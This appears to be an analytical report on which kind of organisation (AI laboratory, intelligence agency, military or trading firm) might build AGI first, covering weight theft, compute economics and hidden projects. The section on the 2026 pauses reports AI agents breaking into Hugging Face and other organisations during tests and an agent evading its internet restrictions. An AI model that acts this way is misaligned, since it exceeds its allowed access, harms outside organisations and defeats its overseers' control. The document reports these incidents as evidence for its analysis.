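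The CIA is also adopting AI quickly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the agency expects to have AI "co-workers" in all its analysis software within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, it tested 300 AI projects in the past year on tasks such as translation and data processing. The CIA's deputy director also said the agency would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology. That is a reason to want its own model, but he was talking about using the companies' models, not replacing them.

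There is no public evidence that any intelligence agency has trained a general model that rivals those of the leading companies. An agency might use commercial models partly to hide a better one of its own, but the NSA seems to want access to more commercial models. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in a new government programme for testing models, which companies join voluntarily.

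### Stealing AGI

An agency that can't build AGI first could try to steal it, which is much closer to its ordinary work. Copying a leading model's weights is far faster and cheaper than training the model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them would take about 90 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

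A thief who has a model's weights and suitable software can do almost anything with it that its builder can, and running a model takes far fewer GPUs than training it. But the thief doesn't get the builder's staff, experience or data centres. Even the NSA, which had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos, had the company's engineers there to help. If a stolen AGI could do AI research, the thief could use it to develop the next version, but an agency with fewer GPUs than the builder would run fewer copies and probably fall behind again.

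Laboratories are probably not secure against the best agencies. In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, even when the theft is their top priority. RAND judged that reaching it would take years and require help from national security agencies. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying V3 would take nearly eight days, giving defenders more time to notice. But Anthropic did not claim that its new standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

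The laboratories may have improved since then, and they have good reason to keep the details private. A government-run project might not be much safer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, warns that a national project would not be easy to secure. Models like Mythos can find security weaknesses, which could help defenders repair them or thieves exploit them.

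No laboratory is publicly known to have lost the weights of a leading closed model to an intelligence agency. The known cases are less serious:

- In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers.
- The same year a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models.
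- In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit Chinese companies.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed only about 1 per cent of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it accused companies, not spy agencies. Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, so an agency that wanted an equally capable one would still need the weights.

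An agency that steals an AGI cannot be the first to build one, because someone else must already have built it. It could still be the first to use an AGI for its own purposes if it stole the weights while the builder was testing the system or deciding whether to release it. The NSA may get early access without stealing anything. Finley reports that under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, companies can volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release. Chinese and Russian agencies have no such access to American models, so they have more reason to steal them.

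## The case for commercial AI laboratories

A commercial laboratory can pursue AGI largely through its ordinary work, because the general model it wants to improve is also the product it sells. A trading firm, an army or an intelligence agency would have to pursue AGI as a separate project. People who expect a laboratory to build AGI first think that a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for the computing power and researchers needed to improve the model again. AI has also begun to do some of the research, which could speed up this cycle.

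### How the loop works

The AI industry often measures computing power by the electricity it uses. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of AI computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt used to answer customers' requests. The remaining $35 million to $40 million would rent another two to four megawatts for research and training, before Anthropic pays its staff.

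This is a recent change. According to Patel, OpenAI's revenue from GPT-4 once didn't cover the cost of running the model, so investors had to pay for nearly everything else.

Patel thinks the loop will concentrate computing power in OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and he expects both to finish the year above 5. Because they earn more per megawatt than anyone else, they can outbid other buyers for new capacity. If this continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

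His figures are imprecise. If the two companies' combined capacity grew from about 4 gigawatts to just over 10, they took a fifth of the 30 gigawatts he thinks the world added in 2026, but he puts their share at about 30 per cent. For that share to be right, each company would have to finish the year well above 5 gigawatts.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that better models earn more. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue in all of 2025, as its models improved. These are the company's own figures, but it published them in a prospectus, where a false number could lead to lawsuits. They don't prove that better models caused the growth, because customers were also finding more uses for AI.

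Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Customers seem willing to pay a lot for a slightly better model. Some of the revenue gap must have other causes, since Chinese firms charge less and give many of their models away.

The evidence that laboratories turn revenue into computing power is stronger still. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about 60 cents per dollar of that quarter's revenue. This spending also roughly agrees with Patel's estimates, which imply that Anthropic had 3.5 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the time. It would therefore have paid $10 million to $11.5 million a year per megawatt.

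Revenue may not buy researchers as easily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but its laboratories may increasingly be hiring from one another.

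More computing power produces better models, but perhaps not a long lead. Patel estimates that China gets less than 10 per cent of the world's new computing power, yet DeepSeek trails the leaders by only four to eight months. Catching up takes fewer resources than leading, partly because a follower can train on the leading models' answers. So the loop may keep the American laboratories in front without ever putting them years ahead.

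Training data could also limit the loop. Stanford HAI cites projections that developers will use up the available human writing between 2026 and 2032, and finds no firm evidence that AI-written text can fully replace human writing in the first stage of training. Laboratories can answer that models such as DeepSeek's R1 learn a great deal by trial and error, which depends more on computing power than on text.

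The claim that AI now speeds up AI research has the weakest evidence, most of it from the laboratories themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, has been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. Growth in use also doesn't show how much the agents help.

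An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest AI was better at carrying out research than at judging its findings.

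The loop also takes money from the other candidates. The Pentagon and the NSA both use laboratories' models, and Patel says that Jane Street is one of Anthropic's biggest customers. He thinks Jane Street makes far more from the models than Anthropic makes in profit by selling them to it. (Jane Street sponsors the podcast, and Patel gives no figures for this.)

### Who has been trying to build AGI

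Companies were not always so far ahead. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list every active AGI project for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). He searched technical papers, the AGI field's own journal and conference proceedings, project websites and press articles. He recorded what kind of institution ran each project and whether it had military connections.

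For the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the search with two more sources, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found projects that Baum had missed, so they revised the count for 2017. A few projects belonged to more than one kind of institution, and others belonged to neither a company nor a university.

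- **Baum's original list for 2017:** 45 projects, with 17 at companies (38 per cent), 20 at academic institutions (44 per cent) and 10 with military links (22 per cent)
- **Revised list for 2017:** 70 projects, with 38 at companies (54 per cent), 21 at academic institutions (30 per cent) and 10 with military links (14 per cent)
- **List for 2020:** 72 projects, with 45 at companies (63 per cent), 15 at academic institutions (21 per cent) and 9 with military links (13 per cent)

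Most of the apparent rise in the corporate share, from 38 to 63 per cent, comes from the new search methods, which drew on a database of companies and so found more of them. On the revised list, the companies' share grew by about eight percentage points in three years, while the academic share fell by about nine.

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this growth might be a sign of what Baum had called "AGI profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term research on AGI also delivers short-term profits. This synergy is essentially the loop, and they described it several years before laboratories earned large sums from it. But they thought growing interest in AI generally could also explain the growth. Only three of the 45 company projects openly gave profit as a goal.

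The count of military links included any connection, even one that had nothing to do with AGI. Most of the nine projects counted in 2020 did basic research, often at American universities with money from DARPA or the Navy's research office. DSO-CA, a project of Singapore's main defence research agency, seems to have stopped by 2020, after its leader left. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

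The "2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy" used only published sources, mostly in English, so it couldn't have found a secret programme. It couldn't establish whether 61 of the 72 projects had a military link. It also found six projects that had been active but not publicly visible in 2017, and suggested that about six more might be hidden in 2020. The six it found were small ventures that hadn't yet put up a website or were keeping quiet while they developed a product, so they are a poor guide to how many projects a government might hide.

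The surveys are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic didn't exist in 2020. OpenAI and DeepMind were already among the four largest of the 72 projects. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were brain simulation projects. None of the 72 belonged to a well-known hedge fund or trading firm.

Stanford HAI reports that companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 92 per cent, while universities working alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and DeepSeek four.

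Epoch AI chose the 95 models by hand, so the list is incomplete. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model can qualify by improving on the state of the art, attracting many citations or more than a million monthly users, having historical significance, or costing over $1 million to train. A secret military model could easily cost that much, but Epoch AI could not count a model it didn't know about. The data therefore cover only publicly known models, among which companies lead by a very wide margin.

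### What experts expect of digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, a related question about "digital minds", or computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated what share of all digital minds each kind of organisation would have produced ten years after the first one appeared. The median estimates were 65 per cent for companies, 15 per cent for governments, and 5 per cent each for universities and open-source developers.

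The 65 per cent figure for companies supports the case for laboratories less than it seems to, because the question was about who would produce the most digital minds, not who would produce the first. Some participants suggested that militaries might get there first, through autonomous robots or other national security work. Another suggestion was that governments might create the early digital minds, but companies would overtake them later because they could make money from producing more. Someone could hold both views and still give companies 65 per cent.

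The argument for military origins has some force. A robot that loses contact with its operators in battle has to understand its surroundings and decide what to do, which might require something closer to a mind than a chatbot. But it also has to work without a distant computer, and the most capable AI models so far run in large data centres. Caviola and Saad list the argument without reporting how many participants accepted it.

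Digital minds are also different from AGI. A system might do all intellectual work without feeling anything, and one that isn't very clever might still have feelings. 89 per cent of the participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so most of them were probably describing a world in which somebody had already built AGI.

### How the resources compare

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter* (2026), a blog post about Jane Street's data centre, mentions its writer's earlier prediction that finance AIs would be the first to become conscious, "since they have the most compute". People often give the same reason for expecting a trading firm to build AGI. By 2026, however, finance no longer had the most computing power.

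| | Money for AI | Largest known computer | AI research staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm (Jane Street) | about $6 billion committed to CoreWeave; other spending unknown | a hall of 4,032 GPUs, or about 8 megawatts | unknown; about 3,500 employees in all | exact figures unknown, but well above government pay |
| Defence ministry (the Pentagon) | $46 billion requested for AI computing | unknown; El Capitan, with 44,544 processors, belongs to the Energy Department | unknown; universities and companies do much of its research | ordinary civil-service scale ends just below $200,000 |
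| Intelligence agency (the NSA) | unknown | unknown | unknown | probably close to civil-service pay |
| Frontier laboratory (Anthropic) | nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter | unknown for a single site; more than 5 gigawatts in all by the end of 2026, on Patel's estimate | unknown | some AI researchers earn many times the top civil-service salary |

Two ratios show how far Jane Street is from the largest builders. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, adds up what those four companies planned to invest in the year. Jane Street's contract with CoreWeave comes to less than 1 per cent of that:

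- $6 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.8 per cent, or about 1 part in 121

The other ratio compares data centres. Jane Street has not said how much power its Texas hall uses, but SuperDataScience's *Building an AI Data Center End to End* describes a room in which about 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs draw 20 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts each. Jane Street's 56 racks hold 72 GPUs each, the same number as Nvidia's GB300 racks, so its equipment is probably similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest one then operating, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts:

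- 4,032 GPUs × 2 kilowatts ≈ 8 megawatts
- 8 megawatts ÷ 946 megawatts ≈ 0.9 per cent, or about 1 part in 117

Both comparisons have flaws. The $725 billion covers a single year and includes spending on things other than AI, while Jane Street will presumably spend its $6 billion over several years. The four companies also rent much of their computing power to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Texas hall is only part of Jane Street's computing capacity. At Patel's prices, $6 billion would rent 100 to 150 megawatts for four years, which is far more than the hall uses but only 2 to 3 per cent of the 5 gigawatts he expects Anthropic to have.

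The table shows what each organisation is known to spend on AI, which can be very different from what it could afford. Jane Street's profit in the first quarter of 2026, $10.3 billion, would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter. The Pentagon's total budget request is more than 30 times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at that rate. The laboratories lead in computing power partly because they spend so much of their money on it, and a rival that did the same could narrow the gap. But this would take years because chips and electricity are scarce. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have already contracted for 40 to 50 per cent of the new computing power coming in 2027.

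### What if investors lose patience?

The laboratories still depend heavily on investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, nearly twice what customers paid it in the first nine months of the year. Patel expects the laboratories to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, but expects the whole industry to spend about $2 trillion on data centres, chips and power. Other companies and their lenders will have to provide most of that money, and they could change their minds, a risk that a rich trading firm or a defence ministry doesn't face.

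A loss of confidence would probably slow the leading laboratories without closing them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter exceeded its computing bill by roughly $6.7 billion, which had to cover salaries and all other expenses. The laboratories would be in more danger if they signed contracts for much more computing power and their revenue then stopped growing. According to Patel, some of the contracts they have begun to sign are based on spending of trillions of dollars a year toward the end of the decade.

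The loop could also make computing power more expensive. Patel thinks that if Anthropic and OpenAI tried to take 70 per cent of the world's computing power in 2028, they might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. At $50 million, a megawatt that earned what Anthropic's best megawatts earn now would leave nothing for research. The loop therefore works at that scale only if each new model earns much more per megawatt than the last.

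### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training because their models had become hard to control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during its own tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

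OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause nearly all training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

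These pauses break the loop at two points. A laboratory that stops training falls behind on the next model, and one that holds back a finished model loses the revenue that model would have earned. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that revenue per megawatt stalls when the best models are not released, because competitors' models start to look good enough. He thinks safety rules slow the leading American laboratories much more than they slow Chinese developers of open models.

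The two-week pause probably did OpenAI little harm, since it was only about an eighth of the average four-month gap between the best closed and open models. During a four-month pause, open models would roughly catch up with OpenAI if it made no progress and they kept improving at their recent pace.

A pause at OpenAI or Anthropic would most likely benefit other AI companies, such as Google, xAI or DeepSeek. To benefit, an army or a hedge fund would need a project close behind the leaders, and none is known to have one. A pause would support the case for militaries more if a government stopped every company from training models but continued training them in its own laboratories.

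### A cheaper way to AGI

The loop favours whoever can buy the most computing power, so the loop would matter less if someone found a method that needed very little. Such a method may well exist, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while Jane Street's hall uses as much electricity as 400,000 brains. AI developers have also become more efficient. Stanford HAI reports that a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to how carefully OLMo's developers chose and cleaned their training data.

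But a more efficient training method would help the laboratories too. If someone found a way to train a model with a hundredth of the usual computing power, Jane Street's 8-megawatt hall could do what takes 800 megawatts today, nearly as much as Colossus 2. Once it learned the method, a laboratory with 5 gigawatts could do what would now take 500. If models kept improving with more computing power, the laboratory would then be just as far ahead as before.

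A small group could still win if it had enough computing power to reach AGI and got there before the laboratories learned how. This is probably the best remaining hope for an intelligence agency with good mathematicians, or for a trading firm that happened to find a new way to learn from noisy data. But it offers just as much hope to a university or a start-up. Many of the small projects that Baum and his colleagues listed used methods very different from those of the big laboratories, and none has publicly taken the lead since.

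The laboratories also have a good chance of finding the cheaper method themselves. They employ many of the people looking for one, and they can test far more ideas than a small group. If AI becomes good at research, they will be able to run more AI systems as researchers than anyone else, and a small group would then need to find the method before those systems did.

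## Whether a secret project could get ahead unseen

The comparison of resources covers only projects outsiders know about. A trading firm, an army or an intelligence agency would look much more likely to build AGI first if it could train a leading model without anyone noticing.

Much of the research on finding hidden AI projects comes from people who want an international agreement to limit AI, since a country that could break the agreement in secret would have little reason to keep it. Their methods often assume there will be inspectors and cooperative electricity companies. No such agreement exists, so for now intelligence services, journalists and a few research groups do the searching.

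### The traces of a large project

Training a large model takes chips, electricity, buildings and people, and each leaves traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) covers most of these traces, including customs records, waste heat and local residents noticing something odd.

| Trace | Who could see it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | chipmakers, server suppliers, customs officers | front companies and smugglers |
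| Electricity use | grid companies | private generators |
| Buildings and waste heat | anyone who buys satellite images | an existing data centre, or several small ones |
| Researchers who stop publishing | colleagues and rival recruiters | staff who never published |
| Leaks | journalists and foreign spies | small teams and harsh penalties for talking |

Chips should be the easiest to trace, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many can be traced publicly. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings that house only 15 per cent, though it looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

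Smuggling makes chips harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators catch between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with 25 per cent as its middle guess. Even in known cases, the number of chips can be unclear. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

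A grid company would notice a large new customer, but it might not know what the customer was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts, and like AI training, they use power around the clock. A government could avoid the grid altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

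Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, fits this pattern. His program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The largest it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test does not show how well the program detects sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. This was a single test with public images, and intelligence services can probably do better.

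Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are useful for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". One of its examples is a known site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs of another known site, xAI's data centre in Memphis, revealed 35 gas turbines, though it had been offered permits for 15.

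Scientists have inferred a secret project from missing publications before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin about it. This method would work poorly in AI today because the companies have stopped publishing too. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recalls that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on how models improve with scale in 2022. A researcher who stops publishing now has probably just joined an AI company. If dozens of well-known researchers left these companies and nobody could say where they had gone, that would be more suspicious, but no such departures are publicly known.

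Leaks may be the most useful trace, since they can reveal what a building is for. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list cooling technicians and hardware sellers among the people who help set up and run a data centre. They expect even a carefully compartmentalised state project to involve enough people for someone to talk. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many secrets have never leaked.

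### The footprint of a hidden run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A secret project that wanted to repeat this in 100 days, with chips that each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need:

- work per chip: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations
- chips: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.5 × 10²¹ ≈ 145,000
- power: 145,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 200 megawatts

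These inputs are reasonable but rough. The figure for Grok 4 is an outsider's estimate. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training, so 4 × 10¹⁴ assumes that 40 per cent of this capacity does useful work. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply a similar rate, about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per chip. For power, Scher and Thiergart give about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the estimated total falls to 145 megawatts.

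The choice of 100 days matters more. A project that took 200 days would need half as many chips and half the power, but its rivals would have another 100 days to improve. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, an improvement Scher and Thiergart put at about 1.6 times a year. But the calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a final run, so a real project would need more computing power.

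A 200-megawatt site would be very hard to hide. It would have 20 times the power of the smallest sites that Clymer's program reliably found. At $50,000 per chip, including the building and power, it would cost about $7 billion.

If the project had methods nine times as efficient, the same result would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That would require roughly 16,000 chips and 22 megawatts and cost about $0.8 billion, a third of what the Pentagon requested for classified AI work. The project could also split the work among three sites of 7 or 8 megawatts each. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller clusters, which makes it easier to hide a project this way.

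But the 16,000-chip run would only match Grok 4, which dates from July 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that language-model training becomes about three times as efficient each year. A ninefold gain at that rate takes two years, so a project that only kept up with everyone else's methods would match Grok 4 in July 2027. By then the leading laboratories would have applied the same methods to much larger machines.

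To lead with 22 megawatts, the project would need methods well ahead of the laboratories' own. If a laboratory used all 946 megawatts of xAI's Colossus 2 for a single run, a secret project with the same kind of chips would have to be about 42 times as efficient to match it. That is nearly three and a half years of progress at the usual rate. GCHQ was about that far ahead on one important idea in cryptography, so such a lead isn't impossible. However, efficiency in AI comes from many separate improvements, and the project would have to find most of them before anyone else.

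### Who could hide a lead?

A government has the best chance of hiding a large project. It can classify the site, pay for it from a secret budget and prosecute anyone who talks. It may not need a new building that satellites could spot. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers whether someone could hide chips in secret rooms at a data centre that inspectors already know about. An intelligence agency could do something similar with the help of a cloud company.

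Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out with full confidence deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site with 145,000 chips is above this range, and one with 16,000 is near the bottom.

A government may be able to hide a project from its own citizens more easily than from rival governments. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes that its leaders kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A modern rival that discovered an AGI project could try to steal the model or speed up its own work. The Manhattan Project still produced the first bomb, though, so a builder can sometimes keep its lead after a leak to a rival.

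China is harder for Western observers to assess. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, there is no settled figure even for the country's total computing power, and analysts have to estimate it from chip supplies or from what Chinese models would need. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips differ by more than 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for nine runs of 145,000 chips each. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a scenario in which a very powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours about it, though its builder could still be a company.

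Trading firms have a different advantage, because nobody finds it odd that they own data centres and refuse to discuss their work. Jane Street's Texas hall draws about 8 megawatts, a level that Clymer's test didn't cover. If each of its 4,032 GPUs does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, as the specifications of similar Nvidia chips suggest, the hall could finish the 16,000-chip run in about 160 days. A firm with the methods and data could therefore train a model like Grok 4 in a building it already owns, possibly without outsiders ever knowing.

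This would be impressive but would leave the firm well behind the laboratories. It would probably have to rent or build far more computing power to overtake them, and its suppliers would see the orders. The public knows about the Texas hall because Jane Street chose to show it to a podcaster. Trading firms are also worse than governments at stopping people from leaving with secrets. In 2024 Jane Street sued two traders who had moved to a rival fund, and the case revealed that the valuable disputed strategy involved Indian options.

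A new algorithm would be the easiest thing to hide, since a few people can keep an idea to themselves. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, one commenter said researchers might well find a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale or computing power. If this is roughly right, a small team could come up with an algorithm in secret but would need a large computer to get most of the benefit, and that computer would leave the usual traces. The remaining 10 per cent could still matter, because a secret project needs only one very good idea that works on a small computer.

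### Secrets inside known companies

The leading laboratories may be best placed to hide a lead. They have the chips, the researchers and a public reason for having both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that an advanced capability typically exists for about three to nine months before it is publicly announced. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, perhaps while they used it to build better systems. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors trying harder to catch up, and a government that might slow them down or stop them.

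Kokotajlo has worked inside a laboratory, but his range is a guess that he doesn't derive from a list of cases. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the same danger, says that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. Both views could be right if the gap is about three months. A nine-month gap would be more than twice the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, and most people would call that large.

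Even a short gap between the laboratories' private and public models weakens the case for hedge funds, militaries and intelligence agencies. An army or trading firm that matched the best public model would still be months behind the laboratories' private ones. If the gap is similar at all the leading laboratories, it doesn't change their ranking, but outsiders underestimate how far ahead of everyone else they are.

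The known cases from 2026 involve delayed release more than secrecy. The public knew about Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted access to it, and the press reported on GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved its release. Neither case shows when the model first had its most important abilities, so they can't confirm Kokotajlo's figure of three to nine months. They suggest that a company can keep a powerful model from most customers for a long time but may struggle to hide its existence.

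A powerful model's actions can also reveal that it exists. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff there could see and investigate what the agents had done. To stay secret, a project testing AGI would need to control it better than OpenAI controlled those agents.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* explains how secrecy could become easier once AI systems do most of the research. At the moment, hundreds of people at an AI company would notice if progress suddenly sped up. If AI systems could replace most of them, a very small group of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could record everything the AI workers did, erase their memories, and use other AI systems to watch the remaining staff for leaks. To avoid suspicion, it might move the replaced staff to other projects instead of dismissing them.

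A company would also have to pay for this without showing investors its best model. The essay takes $10 billion to $100 billion as a plausible cost. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so that range equals about three months to two and a half years of its current computing bill. The company could keep selling weaker models to fund the secret one, or it could partner with trading firms or compete with them, which is close to what Mollick expects.

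Satellites would be little help in spotting a company that used its existing data centres to run thousands of AI researchers, because a data centre doing that looks much like one that answers customers' questions. An analyst might notice that the company had far more computing power than its customers could be using. But she would need to know how much computing power each model takes to run and how many people use it, and companies can keep both figures private.

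Staff could still talk, but outsiders might not believe them. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who announces online that an intelligence explosion has begun. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, many people would take this for more hype. One reader of the essay replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal messages or records of the AI doing research by itself.

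The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. Its reasons for doubt include that the company might need customer feedback to keep improving its models, and that foreign spies would probably find out anyway. Kokotajlo accepts the point about customers, and thinks the company would probably tell the White House, partly to have the president on its side if somebody leaked. The company would then be first to build AGI, but it might have to share control of it almost from the start.

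### If nobody has seen a hidden project

How much the silence means depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice a project if it existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret project rivals the leaders, and then learns that nobody has found one:

- **If outsiders would find such a project 90 per cent of the time:** (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2 per cent
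- **If they would find it 25 per cent of the time:** (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 per cent

The higher detection rate comes from nuclear inspection. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That is probably too optimistic for AI, because treaties let inspectors into nuclear plants and nobody has a similar right to enter data centres. The lower detection rate is Epoch AI's middle guess for chip smuggling. It is probably too pessimistic for a new 200-megawatt site, because a site that size is much harder to hide than a few crates of servers.

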